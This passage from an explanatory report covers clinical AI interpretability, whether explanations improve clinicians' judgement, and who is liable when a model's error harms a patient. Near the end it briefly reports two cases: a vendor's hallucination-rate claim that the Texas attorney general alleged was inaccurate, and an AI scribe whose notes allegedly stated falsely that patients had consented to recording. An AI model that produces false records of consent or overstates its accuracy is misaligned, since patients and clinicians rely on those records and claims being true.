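Attribution methods may not solve this problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP values of 116 features with the effects of changing those features. The correlation was about 0.26 for the size of the effect and close to zero for its direction. A developer could use the values to choose features to test, but not to predict whether strengthening a feature would raise or lower a score.

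### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck builds the named concepts into the model. The model first estimates whether each concept, such as fever or pain in the lower right abdomen, is present, and then uses those estimates to reach its answer. If it wrongly records a fever, a clinician can correct that entry and see how the answer changes. This works only if the answer really depends on the concepts.

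Basu and colleagues tested Steerling-8B, a language model with 33,732 medical concepts. Changing the concepts related to danger corrected 17 of 85 missed dangers but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. The danger-related concepts gave the best results when switched off, although one would expect switching them on to help. Nearly all the concepts had values close to zero, and Basu and colleagues suggest that most of the information bypassed them. A developer who claims that a model reasons through named concepts should therefore show that correcting a concept changes the answer in the expected way.

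### Extracting facts for a simpler model

Another design gives the language model a smaller job. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, describe ClaMPAPP, a system for children with suspected appendicitis. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B, extracts facts from a note into a fixed form, including symptoms, blood results and ultrasound findings.
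2. Ordinary software removes impossible values, such as a temperature above 42°C, and marks them as missing.
3. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, calculates the risk of appendicitis.
4. The language model writes a report containing the risk and the extracted facts.

The researchers trained XGBoost on data from 580 children in Regensburg, then tested the system on 202 others there and 301 in Düsseldorf. For comparison, they asked several language models to make the diagnosis directly.

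| System | Regensburg: missed cases (of 86) | Regensburg: false alarms (of 116) | Düsseldorf: missed cases (of 230) | Düsseldorf: false alarms (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |

ClaMPAPP missed far fewer cases than the same language model alone. In Regensburg, swapping the two halves of each note reduced ClaMPAPP's accuracy from 85% to 81% and Llama's from 66% to 48%.

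The Düsseldorf results are less impressive. ClaMPAPP wrongly flagged 43 of the 71 children without appendicitis, and its accuracy was 81%. Since 230 of the 301 children had the condition, a system that flagged every child would have been 76% accurate. With the notes reordered, ClaMPAPP's accuracy was also 76%, compared with 80% for GPT-5.5.

The tests may also have been too easy. The researchers had no real notes, so they generated synthetic ones from tables of patient data and had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite them. Real notes contain abbreviations, contradictions and copied text. The list of inputs includes the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives. Children who have surgery may stay longer, so this could have given the system a clue to the diagnosis that it would not have in practice.

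Extraction errors remain a risk because the software would reject a temperature of 45°C, but not 39°C in place of 37°C. *DeVisE* used a larger Llama model to extract vital signs from admission notes and found errors in about 5% of cases. A clinician can catch these errors by comparing the form with the note or the patient, which is much easier than checking how a language model weighed the whole note.

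A fixed form, like a fixed list of questions, can expose some omissions. In the anticoagulant case, a blank field for the restart date would have prompted the physician to look for the missing instruction. But a form works better for a defined question, such as whether a child has appendicitis, than for a summary of a complicated hospital stay.

XGBoost is easier to test than a language model because the same inputs always give the same score, but nobody can easily follow hundreds of decision trees. Shapley values can show which facts raised the score. If a hospital wants a calculation that clinicians can follow in full, it could instead use a points-based score, such as the Alvarado score for appendicitis, though this might be less accurate.

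### Which outputs suit the bedside

A clinician needs something they can check in the time they have for one patient, while an auditor can study hundreds of cases to find a pattern.

| Output | Most suitable user | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Links from a summary to its source | Clinician | Open the source and check the sentence |
| Extracted facts on a fixed form | Clinician | Correct wrong values and investigate blanks |
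| Shapley values for a simple risk model | Clinician, with care | See which facts to check first |
| Word attributions for a language model | Developer | Find suspicious influences to test |
| Results of changing sex, race or another fact | Auditor or hospital safety team | Compare outputs across many cases |
| Probe scores | Developer | Build an alarm that sends cases to a clinician |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Developer or auditor | Look for hidden associations, then test them |

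Concept bottlenecks could join the group of methods suited to clinicians if developers show that corrections to the concepts work reliably. Until then, a screen that lets a physician correct a concept could give a false sense of control, because the answer may depend on information that the screen doesn't show.

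## Whether explanations improve clinicians' judgement

Clinicians often ask for explanations, and regulators encourage developers to provide them. This is partly because they hope a clinician who sees a model's reasons will notice when it is wrong. Experiments have found limited support for this. Several found that explanations made people more willing to accept a model's output whether it was right or wrong, though a few found that explanations improved judgement. These results are relevant to an older dispute about whether hospitals should use medical AI that nobody can explain.

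### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The table takes its labels for the four possible outcomes from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. The numbers are invented and show what could happen in 100 cases if the model is right in 80.

| | Output right (80 cases) | Output wrong (20 cases) |
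|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts | Appropriate acceptance: 56 without an explanation, 64 with one | Overreliance: 8 without, 10 with |
| Clinician rejects | Underreliance: 24 without, 16 with | Appropriate rejection: 12 without, 10 with |

In this example, the explanation raises acceptance by 10 percentage points in both columns, from 70% to 80% of right outputs and from 40% to 50% of wrong ones. Clinicians now respond appropriately in 74 cases out of 100 instead of 68, but they are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. They benefit only because the model is usually right. If it were right in only 40 cases out of 100, the same explanation would reduce the number of appropriate responses from 64 to 62. If a trial reports only overall accuracy, readers can therefore mistake greater acceptance of the model's outputs for better judgement.

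Chanda and colleagues used a stricter measure in their study of 46 physicians, counting only cases in which the physician and the model initially disagreed and one of them was right. Physicians switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when the model was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right.

Those averages don't show the effect of the cited passages. As described earlier, physicians were much more likely to give up a right answer when they thought a passage supported the model's wrong one. They were also more likely to adopt the model's right answers when they saw support (77%) than when they didn't (34%). Apparent support was associated with a larger increase in acceptance for wrong answers than for right ones.

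The physicians had some reason to trust the passages. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought the passages supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But a physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to rate the passages as supporting it.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

Before hospitals widely adopted language models, an influential trial tested explanations of X-ray software. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants why patients had acute respiratory failure, with pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as the possible causes. The software rated the likelihood of each cause, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the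 X-ray areas that had influenced the rating.

Each clinician received advice from an ordinary model in three cases and from a deliberately biased one in three others. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

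| Advice | Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%), no heatmap | Change with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial gave no good evidence that heatmaps protect clinicians from the model's bias, though it couldn't rule out a useful effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result from a smaller study of brain scans. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

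These results may not apply to written explanations. Clinicians have to work out for themselves why an area on a heatmap matters, but a language model can generate a sentence that explains it.

### Explanations written by language models

The most direct evidence on written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. Twenty-four worked without a language model. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists), a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons (30), or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23).

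Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without the model, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). However, they also got better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. In the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists who read the reasoning scored 94.0% and those who saw little or no explanation scored 89.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. That comparison leaves out some of the cases where advice could have made the most difference, so it doesn't show that the reasoning was useless.

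The researchers attribute the benefit to physicians recognising the model's errors, but their figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw little or no explanation followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the text they saw was accurate. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. But these percentages rest on very few cases. GPT-4 made four wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and five with little or no explanation, and the 25.0% and 30.6% figures each cover only some of those five.

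The list of five diagnoses did worse. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still chose it at least 63% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of other options. Longer explanations aren't necessarily safer, since the lists were slightly longer on average than the step-by-step reasoning.

Broader research on AI advice also has mixed results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made participants more confident, less likely to ask a follow-up question, and more likely to submit the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the advice was presented, but only the larger gain was significant. Participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with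 an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a language model's explanations clearly helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants scored 72.5% when they saw the model's answers with explanations and 48.5% when they saw the answers alone, while the model scored 60%. The explanations raised participants' agreement with the model's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and raised how often they answered correctly when the model was wrong from 27.5% to 47.5%. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs to check an argument. A clinician may have to examine the patient or search the record to check a model's argument.

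Reviews of medical AI don't establish whether explanations improve clinicians' judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, but it also lists that study among three that showed signs of overreliance or related biases. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that the correctness of the advice and clinicians' existing views of AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

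### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians want explanations for some uses of software more than for others. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, a nurse saw less need for an explanation when software is used to allocate beds than when it is used to distinguish pneumonia from another lung disease. Some participants thought junior staff needed explanations most. Seven participants wanted explanations that fitted their existing way of thinking, and four valued plausible explanations that could support or challenge their view.

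*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, describes a clinician who would open an explanation if the software's risk rating differed from their own, but probably not if the two matched. Checking only disagreements saves time but misses errors that the clinician and the model share. In the Spanish simulation described earlier, doctors often made the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without seeing its answer. The physician in the anticoagulant case agreed with every sentence of the draft, so he would have had no reason to open an explanation.

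How much clinicians like an explanation can also differ from how much it affects their decisions. The radiologists found all three forms of advice about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed explanations of proposed shift plans, but the explanations had no significant effect on how often they accepted a plan or how confident they felt. Eye tracking showed that users looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. Scheduling is not a clinical decision, but a physician could similarly read a model's reasons instead of the patient's notes.

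Trust is also a poor measure of whether explanations help, because more trust improves decisions only if the model is reliable. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review in which clear, relevant explanations could increase clinicians' trust, while confusing ones had no effect or reduced it. Chanda and colleagues instead propose testing designs that make checking easier, such as a warning when the search found weak evidence, or a label showing whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same topic.

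### Whether to require interpretability

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models, such as short points-based scores, whose calculations people can follow. She objects to using an opaque model and explaining its output afterwards. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023), the philosopher Sune Holm reports her claim that such explanations must be wrong because they misrepresent how the model reached its output.

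One case shows the appeal of interpretable models. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their survival. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct the weight given to asthma.

The philosopher Alex John London argues instead that the network's predictions were right for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use them to decide who needs that care. He thinks hospitals should test a system for a specific use and then restrict it to that use. Doing so would have prevented the harm, but someone first had to notice the problem, and a readable model made that easier.

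No current language model meets Rudin's standard. Under that standard, a hospital assessing a defined risk such as appendicitis could use a language model only to extract facts for a readable score, as described earlier. Such a score can't write a discharge summary, so clinicians would have to write it themselves.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that present methods can justify individual decisions. A heatmap shows which parts of an input influenced a model's output but not which features of those parts mattered, so clinicians may assume that the model used the features they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues instead want developers to validate systems on many populations, and to show that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups don't suffer disproportionately.

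A language model can name a finding to explain its answer, but that finding may not have influenced the answer. Bolla and colleagues warn that a fluent but false explanation may lead clinicians to apply the same reasoning to a new case where it doesn't hold. Language models are also harder to validate, because people can ask them almost anything and a supplier can replace the model after testing.

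Defenders of explanations reply that approximate explanations can still be useful. Holm compares explanations with the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Trials so far only partly support the claim about accuracy.

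London argues more broadly that medicine has always used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. London therefore considers it dangerous to choose a less accurate model because it is easier to understand.

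Other philosophers reply that patients benefit from the accuracy of the final decision, not of the model alone. Suppose an opaque model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and a readable one in 14. If clinicians catch 1 of the opaque model's errors and 7 of the readable model's, and change no right answers, 9 errors remain with the opaque model and 7 with the readable one. This reply depends on clinicians catching many more errors when they can follow a model, and none of the experiments above shows that they do so with a readable clinical model.

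The comparison with drugs is also weaker for language models. An aspirin tablet has the same active ingredient as the ones in the trials, whereas a language model's answer can change when the question is reworded or the model is updated. London's argument therefore best supports using a fixed version of a model for a narrow, tested task, and gives little support to using a general chatbot that answers whatever a clinician asks.

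Even a well-tested system may not give patients what they need to make a decision. In an example Holm discusses, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why this operation would be better for her than the alternatives. Holm concludes that validation is not enough when patients and clinicians are supposed to decide together. This is persuasive if the doctor has no other grounds for the recommendation. But if clinical trials and the patient's test results support the operation, the doctor can explain that evidence without knowing how the model works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the wider debate and finds a strong case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all opaque medical AI.

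Patients may also want to challenge a decision, and European law gives some of them grounds to request an explanation. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) notes that the law doesn't specify what a meaningful explanation must contain in clinical practice. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, 2020) lists 13 pieces of information that it should contain, covering the data a system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how it and the clinicians divided the work. The list includes the main findings behind a diagnosis, the alternatives, and what would lead to reconsideration. Providing this information doesn't require tracing the model's full computation.

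*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) argues that existing explanation methods answer few of the questions patients are likely to ask. A patient may want to know why she has one disease and not the one her neighbour had with the same symptoms. Most methods list the features a system generally relies on, but do not show why it gave one diagnosis rather than the other.

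A language model can answer a patient's question directly and in plain words. The answer may not describe the model's computation, but she and her doctor can check the facts it mentions, and she can object if one is wrong. Other items on Ploug and Holm's list are harder to obtain, such as what data the developer trained the system on and who labelled them. A hospital that uses a general model may be unable to tell her, because the supplier may not have disclosed this information.

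## Who is responsible when a model's error harms a patient

The woman in the anticoagulant case could seek compensation for her stroke from the physician who signed the summary, the hospital, the developer or the model supplier. Under American and British law, her best claim is probably against the physician or the hospital, because she can show the error by comparing the summary with the notes. A claim against the developer is harder to prove. New European Union rules will make such claims easier to prove for products first marketed on or after December 9, 2026. Under those rules, a developer can't reduce what it owes a patient by showing that a physician should have noticed the error.

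### The clinician

To win a malpractice claim, a patient must prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and injured her as a result. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances, and courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish it.

The discharging physician clearly owed the woman a duty of care. Her lawyer would argue that a competent physician who sends home a patient with atrial fibrillation makes sure someone restarts her anticoagulant, whoever or whatever drafted the summary. The physician could reply that he read the whole draft and that most of his colleagues would have signed it too. The experiments on review make that plausible, but a court can find a common practice careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, the court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying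 working radios, although few other tugs had them.

She must also show that the drug would probably have prevented her stroke. In a 2007 review of trials, Hart, Pearce and Aguilar found that warfarin, an older anticoagulant, prevented about 64% of strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. Of 100 such patients who have a stroke without the drug, about 64 would have avoided it with the drug, so a court could find that the omission more likely than not caused hers. If the drug prevented only 40% of strokes, she would normally lose, even though going without it had raised her risk by two-thirds.

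The family doctor may share the blame, since he changed her prescriptions without asking why the drug had disappeared. His mistake wouldn't normally excuse the hospital physician, who could have foreseen that the next doctor would rely on the summary.

Advice from a model creates a different risk, because a physician can cause harm by following or rejecting it. In a 2019 article in JAMA, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through the combinations of model advice and physician response, four of which end in harm.

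| The model recommends | The physician | Likely result under the usual standard of care |
|---|---|---|
| The usual treatment, which is wrong for this patient | Follows it | Not liable |
| The usual treatment, which is right | Rejects it | Liable |
| An unusual treatment, which is wrong | Follows it | Liable |
| An unusual treatment, which is right | Rejects it | Not liable |

In each row of the table, liability depends on whether the physician gave the usual treatment, not on whether the model was right. The legally safest course for a physician is therefore to use the model only to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients from strange recommendations but wastes the model's advice in the unusual cases where it could help most. These outcomes could also change over time. If good physicians come to rely on a model for some task, a physician who ignores it may fall below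 the standard of care.

Courts also consider how the physician reached the decision. Sermo, a company that runs an online network for physicians, suggests in *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* that a court may ask whether the clinician evaluated the AI's recommendation critically and whether relying on it was reasonable in that setting. A physician who records why they accepted or rejected the recommendation will find those questions easier to answer.

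### The hospital

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. If the discharging physician is an employee, the woman can sue the hospital for his mistake. Many physicians in American hospitals are independent contractors. If he is one, the hospital may avoid this kind of liability unless she reasonably believed that he worked for it. In England she would normally claim against the NHS trust that runs the hospital, and a national scheme would pay.

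Many American states also hold hospitals responsible for their own carelessness, such as hiring an incompetent surgeon or failing to maintain equipment. The same principle could apply to a language model. The woman could argue that the hospital bought the tool without testing how often it omits instructions about stopped drugs, or that it ignored earlier reports of similar omissions. She could also argue that the hospital allowed too little time to check the draft, for example if it allowed five minutes and a full comparison with the notes takes more than 20.

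A hospital that audits its summaries and finds that they repeatedly omit drugs creates evidence against itself if it does nothing. This might tempt managers not to audit, but a court could also treat a failure to monitor as careless. Many states reduce the temptation by keeping hospitals' internal quality reviews out of court. That protection encourages honest audits but makes it harder for a patient to find out what the hospital knew.

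### The developer and the model supplier

American product law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a defective design or an inadequate warning. Courts doubted for many years that software was a product, but some now accept that it can be. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI after a teenager's suicide, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The chatbot was a consumer product with no physician involved, so the ruling is only a rough guide to clinical software.

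In many states, a patient who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The woman's lawyer could propose a fixed field for each drug the hospital stopped, where the physician must enter a restart date. This is a strong proposal because the field would cost little and doesn't require anyone to understand the model. The lawyer would find it much harder to propose a better design for a model that weighed her symptoms badly.

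In a failure-to-warn claim, a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" may not be enough if the developer knew of a specific weakness. Suppose the developer's tests showed that the tool omitted one in ten instructions to restart a drug. A physician who knew this could have checked the medication notes first, but the general notice didn't identify what to check.

The developer's main defense would be the learned-intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the physician, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. The doctrine doesn't protect a developer whose warning was inadequate, and it assumes that the physician has a real chance to act on what the developer disclosed. It therefore fits a treatment recommendation better than an omission, and hardly fits a product that deals directly with patients.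 In the last phase of Utah's prescription pilot, most renewals would have no physician as intermediary.

FDA review can also affect a patient's claim against a manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that had passed premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. Manufacturers generally don't have this protection for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, such as UpDoc's insulin app, and they don't have it for software that is exempt from device regulation.

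The model supplier is further from the patient than the developer of the clinical product. American courts don't usually hold the maker of a sound general-purpose component liable when another company builds a dangerous product with it. The supplier is more likely to be liable if the component itself was defective or if it helped design the clinical product. This distinction is hard to apply when a general model omits facts from long documents. The supplier could call omission a known limit that the developer should have designed around, while the developer could call it a defect in the model.

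### Contracts that move the loss

Hospitals, developers and suppliers often agree in their contracts who will pay if a patient is harmed. An indemnity clause makes one party cover the other's losses, and a liability cap limits how much that party has to pay. Suppose a hospital pays a developer $200,000 a year, the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, and a court orders the hospital to pay a patient $3 million. Even if the software caused the whole loss, the hospital can recover only $200,000 from the developer.

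Suppliers can also restrict how customers use a model. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. If a developer breaks such a term, the supplier has another argument that it isn't responsible for the harm.

Patients don't sign these contracts, so the contracts don't normally take away a patient's right to sue, but they can affect whether she wins. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a wrongful-death case that reached Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023, involved software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). If other courts reason the same way, a developer could use one sentence in a licence to place responsibility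 on a physician who may never have read it.

### Where opaque models make proof hard

Glenn Cohen, quoted in Medical Brief, says a patient may be unable to learn how the product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the poor outcome. The defendants may also blame one another. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who co-wrote a later report on AI in medicine with Cohen, considers courts well equipped to resolve the legal issues.

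These difficulties affect the woman's claim against the developer more than her claim against the physician. She can prove the omission with just her notes and the summary, and her claim against the physician doesn't depend on why the model left the line out. But one omission proves little against the developer, because every summary leaves something out and no reasonable buyer expects perfection. She would need to show a pattern, which means obtaining the developer's test results or complaints from other hospitals.

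If a patient is harmed because a model omitted a drug, rerunning the model may not help her show that a different design would probably have prevented the error. The supplier may have replaced the model, and its output can vary anyway. An audit log would show only what happened once. Her expert would have to run both designs on many similar records and compare how often each omits the drug.

Causation is even harder to prove when the error is a diagnosis. If a physician accepts a model's wrong diagnosis, the patient may have to show that the physician would have reached the right one alone. A developer could argue that its product made no difference, because doctors in the Spanish simulation often made the same mistakes as the model on their own.

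### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products first marketed or put into use after December 8, 2026. (The original text and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* give December 9, but a correction in May 2026 moved it a day earlier.) Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, which will probably govern many claims about clinical software for several years. A developer that replaces the model inside an older product may bring it under the new rules if the change counts as a substantial modification.

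The directive explicitly counts software as a product, whereas the old rules left this unclear. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's introductory text treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive covers a tool whether or not it is a medical device or a high-risk system, so it includes the summary tool that could escape the AI Act's main duties. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

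A patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the instructions and any reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. The developer may instruct physicians to compare every draft with the notes, but the patient could reply that a developer can easily foresee that busy physicians won't.

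She can also ask the court to make the developer disclose evidence if she first presents enough to make her claim plausible. The notes and the summary would probably be enough. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also order the developer to present the material in an understandable form. For a language model, that could mean a table of omission rates, which could decide the case, rather than a file of several billion numbers from which she could learn nothing.

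The directive then lets a court presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove:

| What the court presumes | When it does so | How this could apply to the missing anticoagulant |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The developer refuses to hand over its tests |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Of little use if the tool isn't a device and few such rules cover it |
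| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Probably not, since the draft looked normal |
| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A stroke is a typical result of losing an anticoagulant |
| Defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and the patient shows that the point is likely | Tests show that the tool often omits instructions to restart drugs, but nobody can explain why |

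The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. In the last row, the woman still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the model's opacity alone isn't enough to show that. Physicians also leave things out of summaries, so a court may decide that a tool that omits less than they do is as safe as people can expect.

A developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given existing scientific and technical knowledge. That defence would be weak for omissions, because researchers have measured them repeatedly. The developer remains responsible for defects caused by later updates under its control, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

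Under the provision most important for clinical review, the developer's liability to the patient doesn't fall when a defective product and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. Suppose a court values the woman's losses at €500,000 and considers the physician's failure to check the notes the larger cause. If the tool was defective, she can still collect the full amount from the developer, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. No contract can exclude or limit the developer's liability to her. A clause leaving final decisions to doctors could still affect how safe a court thinks people can expect the tool to be, but it couldn't protect the developer by itself.

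A model supplier can be liable as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. A hospital that builds its own tool may also count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. It is less clear how this definition applies to a public hospital, since putting a product into service requires a commercial activity. A hospital that counts as a manufacturer might still be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties for an in-house device.

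Patients have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. They must also generally sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is much shorter, and a court can't order a defendant to disclose evidence the defendant no longer has.

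The new directive covers only economic operators such as manufacturers and importers. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier, including some against organisations that use AI. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October. Claims against European clinicians and hospitals therefore still depend on each country's law.

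Great Britain isn't bound by the directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the old European rules, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers software that a company supplies without a physical product.

### What mock jurors decide

In the United States, juries decide many of the malpractice claims that go to trial, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge physicians who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which a physician chose a drug dose and the patient was harmed. An AI recommended either the usual dose or an unusual one, and the physician either accepted or rejected its advice.

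Participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the AI's advice when it recommended the usual dose, but rejecting a recommendation for an unusual dose didn't protect the physician in the same way. This differs from the legal table above, where a physician who gives the usual treatment is safe whatever the model recommends. Jurors may be more willing to accept reliance on AI as reasonable than legal doctrine suggests.

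*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or lung cancer. If the AI had found the brain bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Without any AI, 56.3% sided with the patient over the brain bleed, only 6.3 points more than when the AI had also missed it, so the AI's matching mistake gave the radiologist no clear protection.

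Some participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. Among those judging the case in which the AI had found a brain bleed, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. A hospital that keeps good figures on false alarms could therefore help its physicians defend a reasonable decision to ignore an alarm.

The results suggest that the checking tools described earlier could increase physicians' legal risk. If a second model had flagged the missing anticoagulant and the physician had dismissed the alert, the log would have become evidence against him. Clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya didn't act on many valid alerts, and in an American court each one could look like an ignored warning. Physicians might respond by following every alert, including the wrong ones. However, the experiments used short written stories, and the participants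 didn't hear competing experts or deliberate together. Participants also judged only the physician, so the experiments can't show how a jury would divide blame between a physician and a developer.

### Real cases and settlements

There is little case law on language models in clinical care, so lawyers have to reason from cases about older software. In a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Mello and Guha identified 51 court decisions about physical injuries involving software. They found that patients had sued over software that was used to manage care, advised clinicians or ran inside medical devices. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), for example, a federal appeals court revived a claim over the design of a hospital's ordering software, brought after a surgical patient suffered a brain injury.

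The clearest official action over a clinical language model concerned a company's advertising, not an injury to a patient. Pieces Technologies, of Dallas, sold a product that summarised patients' records and drafted notes, and at least four large Texas hospitals supplied it with patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated under the state's deceptive trade practices law and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate.

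In the settlement, announced in September 2024, Pieces agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises and to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses. It denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. Even then, the rate wouldn't cover omissions such as the missing anticoagulant.

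In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it had used an AI scribe to record consultations without permission. According to the complaint, some notes falsely stated that patients had agreed to the recording. If so, the false statements would have damaged the records the hospital needed for its own defence.

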